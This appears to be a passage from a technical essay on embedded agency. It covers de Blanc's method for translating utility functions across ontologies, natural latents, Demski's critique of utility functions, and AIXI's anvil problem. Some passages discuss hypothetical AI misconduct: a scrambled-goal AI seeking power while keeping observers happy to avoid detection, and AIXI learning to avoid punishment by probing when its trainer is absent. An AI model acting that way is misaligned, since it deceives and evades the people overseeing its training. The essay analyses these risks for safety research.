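The utility function $U$ accepts only old states, so de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into an old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it first and applying $U$ to the result. The map may be uncertain. For each new state $j$ it gives a probability $\phi_{ij}$ to each old state $i$, and the translated utility is the average

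$$U'(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they are identical except for their labels, $\phi$ should match each state with its copy. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should come close to such a match. The third requirement matters most, because an agent would have no reason to switch to an exact copy of its model. De Blanc expects two models of the same reality to resemble that reality and therefore each other.

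To measure how good a match is, he adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps should allow either model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the old model's transition for that action, and translate the result back. This gives the matrix $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$.

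De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This is the score that a player of Solomonoff's prediction game would lose on average by announcing $q$ when $p$ is the truth. It is 0 if the two agree. If something is certain to happen and $q$ gives it a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if $q$ gives it no chance at all, the loss is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimize

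$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The formula in de Blanc's paper has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the two output terms. This must be a mistake, because the output matrices produce symbols, which both models share, so there is nothing to translate back. In his example, the first product would require multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 4 matrix, which is impossible. His text describes the version given here.

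### A corridor with one more place

The agent at first believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. One could also argue, with more difficulty, for the fourth place, which is one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other answer seems wrong to him.

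He used hill-climbing, a search that starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the result. It found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ gave each new place these probabilities of being each old place:

| $\phi$ | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
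| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction was:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New place 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New place 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New place 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
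| New place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New place 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under $\phi$, the two new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new second and fourth places correspond to the old second and third. The new middle place is about equally likely to be the old second or third place.

The output terms determine how $\phi$ matches the ends. If $\phi$ matched the new fourth place with the old right end, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent sees the right end there. The agent actually sees neither end there, so the penalty would be infinite.

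The inner places cannot match perfectly. If the agent moves left from the new fourth place, it arrives at the new third. In the translation to the old model, the fourth place becomes the old third, the step left leads to the old second, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps that to the new second place with probability 0.715 and the new third with probability 0.270. Since the new third is the correct answer, this adds 1.89 bits to the sum. The full sum is about 9.9 bits. A symmetrical pair of maps, with 0.5 for each half of the middle place and 0.71 and 0.29 in the inner columns of $\phi^{-1}$, lowers the sum to 9.8, so the slight imbalance between 0.503 and 0.496 comes from the search and not from the corridor.

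Once we have $\phi$, translating a goal takes one multiplication. De Blanc translated the right-end goal this way. The table below shows how the same map translates the other three goals.

| Goal | Utility of the four old places | Utility of the five new places |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the second place | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Stay away from both ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
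| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

The first goal carries over unchanged, and the third changes only by a rounding error. The second goal spreads across two places. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the original goal doesn't determine which one the programmers wanted. The map gives full value to the place one step from the left end and half value to the place two steps from the right end.

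An agent that can walk to the second place will still go there. But suppose it has to choose between standing in the middle for certain and a gamble that puts it on the second place half the time and at an end otherwise. It values the middle at 0.503 and the gamble at 0.5, so it takes the middle. If the programmers meant one step from the left, the middle is worth nothing to them and they would want the agent to gamble. The procedure has used facts about movement and vision to make a value judgement, of the same kind that the diamond maximizer has to make about carbon isotopes.

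De Blanc reports that one can translate from one model to the other and back and nearly recover the original information. For a trip that starts in the old model, the product of the printed matrices is

$$\phi\phi^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.014 & 0.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.851 & 0.142 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.134 & 0.855 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

His paper has 0.137 instead of 0.001 in the first row, which is an error because the third column would then add up to more than 1. The corrected matrix supports his claim better than the printed one. The claim is much weaker for a trip that starts in the new model. A trip from the middle place returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end at the second place (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

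### Objections to the map

De Blanc wrote that he wanted to start discussion of the subject rather than settle it. He called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter considered any specific algorithm premature because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions.

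Another commenter in that discussion asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, so exchanging the truth and the approximation changes the result. It gives an infinite penalty to an approximation that rules out something that happens, but only a mild one to an approximation that allows things that do not happen, so it favours maps that spread their probability. If $\phi^{-1}$ sent each inner place of the old corridor to just one new place, and so never to the middle, the penalty would be infinite.

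Repeated translation can blur a goal because its value spreads further each time. Suppose an agent's goal is to stand on the second place. After the agent translates this goal into the new model and back, the four old places are worth 0, 0.851, 0.142 and 0. After a second round trip, they are worth 0, 0.743, 0.242 and 0. An agent that adopted a series of theories, each time translating the latest version of its goal, could blur the goal in the same way. De Blanc's plan mostly avoids this because each new model gets its utilities directly from the programmers' original model.

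A different criticism concerns goals that come in degrees. Suppose an agent believes that the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along it as possible, so position 4 is worth 4. It then finds that there are really 100 positions, from 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If $\phi$ rounds down, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and position 50 is worth 5. The agent then has no reason to move from 40 to 49, although a person with the same goal would surely want to.

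However, $\phi$ does not have to round down, because it maps to probabilities. If position 45 corresponds to the old 4 and the old 5 with equal probability, it is worth 4.5. The last row of the table of corridor goals supports this, since the middle place gets a value of about 1.5, halfway between its neighbours. The objection still has some force, because de Blanc's criterion refers only to predictions, so whether the values turn out smooth depends on how the two models happen to fit together.

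The critic who raised the staircase problem proposed making smoothness an explicit aim. The designers would give each possible utility function a prior probability, and the agent would adopt the most probable one for which the new positions within each old position have the right average value. On the line, the staircase meets this condition, and so does a straight slope of one tenth per position, lowered by 0.45 to give the right averages. Lowering it doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the prior favours smooth functions, the agent adopts the slope. The prior could also reasonably favour functions that a short program can compute or functions that respect the symmetries of the world.

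Suppose a robot is risk-averse about one resource, so it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. If it discovers a second resource, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be risk-averse about that one too. The designers have to supply preferences about how the robot's preferences should extend to the new resource.

The same critic doubted that the agent would need to construct $\phi$, because the evidence that makes a scientist adopt a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity limited relative velocities, but it also included rules for combining them and for calculating how acceleration changes them. Similarly, the agent in the corridor would probably know where it had found the extra place. This argument is convincing for theories that grow out of their predecessors, where a search for $\phi$ could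 even discard information that the agent has. The argument does not help if a system learns a new model from scratch, or if it improves its model without recording what the old parts became.

De Blanc's method is for agents that replace one model with another, but some agents never do this. If the designers write the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, as in AIXI-atomic, the agent keeps that ontology however badly it fits, and there is no crisis from the agent's point of view. The designers of such an agent would have to find out that a translation was necessary before they could apply one.

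### What could happen if the translation fails

Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of failures in October 2011, which LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page lists. He thought de Blanc's approach was sensible and asked how bad things could get if an approach like it failed.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
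| Its utility function is scrambled, and it cannot influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can influence the result | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | The change is hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

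Armstrong thought the first case unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would have caused the crisis. In the second case, utility might depend on microscopic details of a chaotic system that no action can steer, and he expected such an AI to do nothing. In the third case, the AI would want something bizarre and still seek power to get it, but people might notice the problem because the goal was so strange. He thought a noisy copy of the old goal would be worse, because human values are complicated enough that a distorted version could be disastrous while looking much like the original from outside.

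Commenters mostly disputed the idea that a scrambled AI might be harmless. One argued that an AI with little influence over its utility would act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it had more, or gather resources to find out whether it had any. Another described an AI that cares only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets a very improbable condition, and argued that it would still take over the universe in case the planet exists. Armstrong answered that he meant an AI for which influence is impossible, not just difficult. A commenter replied that the AI could not be sure of that, since its hardware might be faulty, and that no other action would serve its goal better than investigating.

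A further comment described how an AI might stay active without any overall goal. Suppose the AI has built a subsystem that manages its memory and does some planning of its own. If the AI's main goal stops favouring any action over another, the subsystem could take over the whole machine. Designers who want the AI to shut down quietly then would have to build in that behaviour beforehand.

The ranking of dangers is also doubtful. An AI of roughly human ability with a scrambled goal could see that keeping its human observers happy was useful, so people might not detect its goal any sooner than a slightly distorted one. One commenter thought the whole discussion depended too much on a design in which humans write the prior and the utility function in the same terms. In more realistic systems, they argued, the question is how well values generalize to new situations of every kind, and a system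 whose values had generalized well before a crisis would very probably continue to apply them well. If that is right, testing how a system applies its goals in unfamiliar circumstances is more useful than preparing for one dramatic change in its model of physics.

### Natural latents

De Blanc tries to match every state of one model with states of the other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when one can be sure that a single concept in one model has a counterpart in another, whatever the other model's internal structure. This matters for goals because, according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, human values apply to variables in people's world-models, not to the low-level state of the whole universe.

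A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ of two parts of the world, a latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once one knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. The latent accounts for everything that links the two parts.
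- **Redundancy:** one can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Redundancy holds because you can get a good estimate of the temperature by measuring any one of several well-separated regions of the gas. Mediation holds because, once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules' motion in one region from their detailed motion in another.

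The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation and let $\Lambda'$ satisfy redundancy. Then $\Lambda'$ can be computed as a function of $X_1$ or as a function of $X_2$, and the two functions always give the same value. Given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the values of the two functions are independent too. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value given $\Lambda$.

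The approximate version uses conditional entropy, $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$, which is the uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda'$ after one learns $\Lambda$. It is 1 for a fair coin flip that $\Lambda$ tells one nothing about, and 0 if $\Lambda$ settles the matter. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{red}$ for each of the two observations, then

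$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell work out a case with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is in the majority, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. One model could explain the flips by the coin's bias, while another might have only the concept of which side comes up more often. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch satisfies redundancy approximately, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

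The uncertainty about the first majority after seeing the second batch averages 0.058 bits, almost all of it from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so a second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such coins make up 6 per cent of the possibilities, and they leave roughly 1 bit of doubt. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority perfectly, a more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

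The translation goes in only one direction. The coin's bias determines which side usually wins, but heads usually wins whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.9. If both models used natural latents for the same observations, each latent would determine the other.

A second theorem identifies the concepts that are safe in every case. Suppose Alice has a latent that satisfies mediation, and Bob makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ with some other latent that also satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing Bob's, if and only if hers is natural. The first theorem proves the "if". The "only if" holds because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

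The result is encouraging for de Blanc's agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature. If the agent's quantum model predicts the same readings from two parts of the region as its classical model did, and explains everything that links them, then some function of the quantum model's variables gives the old temperature, at least approximately, even if the designers did not foresee quantum mechanics. De Blanc's method cannot guarantee this, because the best match between two models may still be poor.

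The guarantee is limited because natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either observation alone and that explains all of the connection between the two, and such quantities are rare. People also care about many things that no ordinary pair of observations reveals, such as whether someone is secretly unhappy. Finally, the theorem proves that a translation exists but does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to discover which words refer to which latents. The programmers of a diamond maximizer would face the same search in a model with a million variables.

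The two models must also make the same predictions about the observations in question. They can't agree on everything, because an agent usually changes its theory when a new one predicts something better. The theorem allows disagreement about other observations, but it is fragile if the agreement about $X_1$ and $X_2$ is only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out this weakness themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A commenter on the post noted that 50 bits of evidence can be enough to turn one distribution into another with different natural latents. A reply questioned whether this is a fault, since the result of a decisive experiment on the brain might fit into a few words and still justify dividing brain activity into quite different parts.

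Natural latents also have a looser, "stochastic" definition. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent fits this definition, another exists that fits the stricter one with a comparable error. They offered a bounty for a proof and then published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that, after about 20 hours of work, they found a fatal flaw in one step of that proof. A note added to the original post a year later announces a new proof. The theorems about translation use the stricter definition and do not depend on the conjecture.

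### Utility without fundamental states

De Blanc's map and natural latents both link the terms of one model to those of another. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) questions the assumption that makes translation necessary, that utility must be a function of complete physical descriptions of the world. On that view, which he calls reductive utility, an agent that values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and that function stops working when the agent's model of physics changes.

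Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory gives probabilities and values to *events*, which are things an agent can think about, such as "there is a diamond in the box". Tables and quarks have equal standing, and a complete description of the world need not exist. The values have to fit together. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

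$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

An agent that learns about nuclei can add new events to its list without deleting the old ones, so "there is a diamond in the box" keeps its value. Suppose this value is 10, and the agent now distinguishes pure carbon-12 diamonds from mixed ones, with probabilities of one quarter and three quarters. The formula requires only that the two new values, weighted by these probabilities, average 10. They could be 10 and 10, 13 and 9, or 40 and 0. Like the averaging condition for the line with 100 positions, the formula preserves the old value and leaves the agent to decide how much the new distinction matters.

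Demski also objects to the requirement that a computer be able to calculate utility from a complete description of the world. He imagines an agent that gains 10 utility if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. If the agent never presses the button, no program can confirm this by checking each day, because there are always more days to check. But the agent can still value its options by assigning a probability to eventually pressing the button and revising it each day.

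A reviewer whose critique was published with the post agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. In the reviewer's view, a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the values of those propositions, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents within the world they model, while acknowledging that it has limitations too.

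## Learning about a world that contains the learner

De Blanc's map and natural latents both concern an agent that already has a good model of the world. If the agent is part of that world, it also faces an earlier problem, naturalized induction, when it learns the model. Bensinger states the problem more exactly by saying that the learner has to treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. A robot would have to treat a camera image as a state of certain circuits and its forecast of tomorrow's weather as a state of others. On this view, anything that can happen to circuits could also happen to the image or the forecast.

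He sees the task as one way into two larger problems: which hypotheses a safe AI should be able to consider, and how probable each should be before the AI has any data. He lists five subproblems:

- finding the limits of systems that approximate AIXI, and stating their failures in formal terms;
- choosing a format for hypotheses, which could be programs, abstract machines called automata, or the structures that logicians use to interpret sentences;
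- deciding how wide a range of hypotheses to allow, when people are unsure whether physics permits time travel or machines more powerful than any Turing machine;
- finding reasonable prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses, which link the agent's internal representations to physical states;
- taking account of the reasoner's own existence, for instance when it may have copies and does not know which copy it is.

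### Soares's three questions

Solomonoff's prediction game needs a set of environments, a way to score the player in each one, and a weight for each score. Soares asks what should replace these when the environment computes the player.

Solomonoff's set of environments contains every program, but almost none of these programs contain the learner. A program that only prints alternating 0s and 1s contains no robot, so it would be strange to grade a robot on how well it predicts that program from the inside. The obvious alternative is to count only the programs that embed the learner's algorithm, but Soares reports that intuitions about embedding have been difficult to formalize. A definition that requires the algorithm's code to appear word for word in the program's memory excludes a world like ours, where the code exists as electric charges in a chip. Allowing any way of decoding the world's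 states is too broad, because even a clock would then embed every algorithm. A clock passes through a long series of different states, and a table could match each state to a step of any computation.

The set must also contain the real world. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision, but that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries. A set limited to present-day physics would have the same defect as AIXI-atomic.

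Scoring is harder because a physical learner can change what it will have to predict. Under Solomonoff's logarithmic score, a robot that watches traffic loses points with every unexpected car, but it could avoid almost all of this loss by pointing its camera at a blank wall. Soares asks whether a learner should get a better score for building new sensors, or for making its environment easier to predict. The environment can also change the learner. If a power surge rewrites half of a robot's code on turn 500, it is unclear whether the robot's predictions on turn 501 should count towards the original algorithm's score.

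The last question is which simplicity weighting to use. Solomonoff's weights depend on the choice of a universal machine, but this choice has only a limited effect on prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) recalls that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it, and that switching machines changes this length by at most a constant. If a 300-bit translator lets the new machine run the old one's programs, no sequence's shortest program grows by more than 300 bits.

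This reassurance applies to programs that print sequences. An embedded learner needs to measure how simple possible realities are, and nobody can measure the length of a reality before deciding what kind of thing a reality is. Even if realities are programs, the shortest program that prints the learner's data may differ from the simplest world in which a learner would receive that data. A few short laws could produce an enormous universe with the learner in one corner, and specifying the corner might take more bits than stating the laws.

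Soares expects the answers to these questions to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, but he wants them for the same reason he values Solomonoff's theory.

### An inductor that is too big for its own hypotheses

Size is another obstacle, because a Solomonoff inductor has to be larger than its environment. It runs every program, and one of them is assumed to be the real environment, so a machine inside that environment cannot carry out Solomonoff induction.

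Limiting the programs does not help. Suppose that designers build an inductor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. If $t$ is 1,000 and the length limit allows a million programs, running all of them takes up to a billion steps per turn. Any program that computes the world containing the inductor must also compute the inductor, so it needs at least as many steps per turn. The inductor considers no program that takes more than 1,000 steps, so it gives its own world a probability of zero.

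If the designers raise $t$ to a billion, the inductor needs up to $10^{15}$ steps per turn, and its world is again too big for the list. In general, the inductor takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which is more than $t$ whatever limits they choose. AIXI has no time limit, but it considers only computable environments, and none of these can contain AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable.

The argument rules out an exact model of the world, but not a useful one. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, points out that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as a galaxy, and that a small program can encode generalizations about programs larger than itself. A program that takes 1,000 steps might predict quite well how much heat a computer gives off. But realizability fails, so Solomonoff's guarantee no longer applies.

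Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. The agent may know every line of a program that is too big to run and still not know whether it will print a 0 or a 1 next. The answer follows logically from what the agent knows, so ordinary probability theory requires the agent to assign it a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but the agent needs a probability in between. This kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*.

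Under logical uncertainty, an agent's beliefs depend on how much it has thought as well as on what it has seen. Suppose an agent has not finished calculating what a large program will print next, and estimates a 90 per cent chance that it will be a 1. If the agent then observes a 1, it should keep 90 per cent of the program's weight, where a Solomonoff inductor would keep all or none of it. If the agent later finishes the calculation and learns that the program prints a 0, it has to remove the program, although it has received no new data. Soares suggested that a logically uncertain version of Solomonoff induction might work for embedded agents, but wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

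### The Heating Up game

Acting raises a further difficulty, which Soares illustrates with the *Heating Up* game, the overheating processor example from the start of the first section. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which means finding the input of a function that is easy to compute forwards but takes a great deal of computation to undo. The box destroys itself and the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent.

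| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Action P | 1 | 0 |
| Action X | 10 | 0 |

If the agent has a probability $p$ of finishing the calculation without overheating, trying it is worth $10p$. The agent should try if $p$ is above 0.1 and otherwise take the single prize. To estimate $p$, it has to know how its processor and cooling system work and how long its search will take.

No environment in the Legg-Hutter measure can express this game. One agent might find X by trying billions of inputs and overheat, while another has X in memory from the start and stays cool. Both send the same action, X. The game has to give the first agent a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 10, but a Legg-Hutter environment computes rewards from the list of actions it has received, and the two lists are identical. Formally, if agents $A$ and $B$ always act alike, then $R_M(A) = R_M(B)$ for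 every environment $M$. Dividing the rewards by ten, to keep total reward between 0 and 1 as the measure requires, makes no difference.

Changing the measure so that environments also receive the agent's running time might be enough for this game if every agent ran on the same chip. But the heat also depends on the hardware, so a general solution would require explaining how an algorithm and its hardware are part of a world, which is the question of embedding again. Soares adds that scoring the agent requires a way to identify what it could have done, and nobody understands such counterfactuals well either.

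AIXI-tl would do badly at the game. It runs through its entire list of programs on every turn, so it could overheat before it took even the safe prize. After a series of such boxes, it would have received 0 for everything it tried, and the simplest explanation on its list might be that the boxes are empty. Even if it learned to associate the losses with heat, it could not cool down by computing less, because its design fixes the amount of computation it does each turn.

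### The anvil problem

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) calls the agent in Hutter's two-machine model Alice and its environment Everett. Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last bit or reverses it. Each starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If Alice writes a 1 and gets a 1 back, "always 1" and "copies" rise to 50 per cent each and the other two fall to zero. If her goal is to receive 1s, she can now write 1 forever without finding out which hypothesis is true.

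With billions more hypotheses, Alice could learn to deal with very complicated environments, but every hypothesis would be about which bits Everett will write. None could describe Everett erasing her memory or switching her off. Bensinger remarks that a volcano harms a robot by destroying it, not by sending unhelpful bits to its sensors.

The best-known consequence is the *anvil problem*. A robot controlled by AIXI may drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it predicts that observations and rewards will continue afterwards. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger says it is hard to know what AIXI would predict it will see after the anvil falls. If it has only ever observed a laboratory, it will probably predict that it will keep seeing the laboratory. If its camera lens sometimes gets dirty, it might predict a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

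Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of adding programs that halt, or that print a special symbol for death and nothing afterwards, because a rule for stopping makes a program longer. If "stop when the anvil lands" takes 20 bits, the program with that rule is about a million times less probable than the same program without it. It stays that much less probable until the anvil lands, because the two programs produce the same output up to then.

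Xia objects that a Solomonoff inductor can predict an ending. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, one of its top predictions should be 2, followed by zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a robot's experiences before it jumps off a cliff will be a complicated mixture in which every run of zeros and every punishment has ended, which is nothing like a countdown. This is a good answer, but Xia's example narrows the dispute. An agent that only counts reward would avoid endless zeros just as it would avoid death, so it doesn't need a concept of death, only experiences that make permanent zeros the best prediction.

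AIXI has the same problem with damage and upgrades that it survives. It predicts that its future actions will result from applying its formula to its memories, and it has no hypothesis on which those actions depend on a physical device that stores the memories and can fail. It therefore cannot work out that a faulty memory chip will make it choose badly, or that a faster processor will help it choose well. A person who has never taken a hallucinogen, by contrast, can study its effects on other people's brains and infer how it would affect their own, because they assume the brains are similar. Bensinger argues that AIXI has no basis for such an inference, and that even two physically identical AIXI agents could never fully understand each other, since neither is among the other's hypotheses.

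A commenter on Bensinger's post wondered whether this flaw could serve as a safeguard, since an AI that tried to seize more computing power might reprogram its own computer by mistake and destroy itself. Bensinger thought such an AI would more likely fail to become generally intelligent. He worried mainly that careful researchers would waste their time on designs like AIXI while a less careful project built something dangerous by cruder methods.

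### Whether training could make AIXI careful

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia first proposes giving AIXI more data about itself. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the state of each transistor in an AIXI-tl. Bensinger accepts that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's output, perhaps perfectly. But it would still calculate its future actions as if its formula and memories could not change, because no scanner reading can alter that part of its design.

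The next proposal follows Hutter's suggestion that a human watch AIXI and control its rewards. The trainer could lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil, and raise it when the robot moves away from a volcano. AIXI would then avoid the danger without understanding it. Bensinger doubts that this would work for tasks that require going near the danger. A trainer can keep a robot that is curing cancer away from cliffs, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement would end the training.

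Near misses might teach AIXI about threats to its hardware. In a controlled setting, engineers could hold a magnet to one of the fuses so that AIXI notices its right arm slowing down. Xia argues that after many such lessons, it would have an accurate model of its hardware. Solomonoff inductors are extremely good at generalizing, so after encountering eight deadly things that hurt more as they get closer, AIXI should expect the same of a ninth. Bensinger doesn't dispute AIXI's skill at prediction, but he thinks it would learn what its trainers consider dangerous instead of what is dangerous. If a threat were so unusual that the trainers would not notice it, AIXI could correctly predict that nobody would press the punishment button. And if tampering with its memory made it forget the tampering, it could not learn from the experience.

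Small punishments also fail to convey how much there is to lose. Suppose AIXI plans 1,000 turns ahead, can earn at most 1 per turn and currently earns 0.1, so it expects 100 if it stays where it is. Its trainers have always deducted 5 when it came close to a cliff. It gives a 1 per cent chance to the hypothesis that every turn at the bottom pays 1, and otherwise expects to go on earning 0.1. Jumping is then worth

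$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 100 - 5 = 104,$$

so AIXI jumps. An agent with the same hopes for the bottom of the cliff, but which knew that the fall would otherwise kill it, would replace the 100 in this sum with 0. Jumping would be worth 5, and it would stay where it was.

A deduction of 10 would stop AIXI here. If AIXI gave the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, the trainers would have to deduct more than 450. Bensinger estimates that a reliable deterrent might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could collect up to its horizon, and avoiding such a punishment could dominate everything it does. He rejects infinite punishments because even a tiny probability of one would outweigh every other consideration.

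AIXI would also notice that the trainer's hands move towards the button before each punishment, and would suspect that it could approach the cliff safely if the hands were gone. A good experimenter would test this at the first opportunity. The test would seem to succeed, because without a trainer, AIXI would not be punished for going near the edge.

Xia then suggests that engineers deceive AIXI by starting it in a simulated hell, so that it would expect to return there if it lost its body. Bensinger replies that a fear strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing this belief will probably distort its other decisions too. If AIXI does test its beliefs about its past, it may discover that people put it in a simulation, but it would learn nothing from this about what anvils do. Deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death would be impractical, because somebody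 would have to list in advance every image that a camera might record just before AIXI's death.

A more promising reply is that AIXI could learn from damage to its outputs. Some of its hypotheses describe worlds in which, after a certain event, the signal for "left arm" moves the right arm or moves nothing. AIXI would treat such damage as an ordinary change in how the environment responds. Xia therefore proposes showing AIXI that its actions achieve nothing while its motor is dead. Bensinger objects that AIXI might expect to affect the world by some other route once its whole body was gone, just as some people believe that brain damage impairs the mind but death frees it. That is possible, but he gives no reason why such a hypothesis should be simpler than one in which dead motors stay dead. Later researchers developed the reply into formal repairs of AIXI. The reply covers damage between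 the decision and the movement more easily than damage to the process that makes the decision.

Xia's most ambitious argument is that AIXI already contains the solution. If a naturalized reasoner is computable and predicts better, it is already among the programs AIXI uses to make predictions, and AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger answers that AIXI favors programs only for being short and predicting its past input, so for every program that correctly predicts that death ends AIXI's experience, there will be a shorter one that fits the same past input but predicts that experience continues.

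### What the exchange left open

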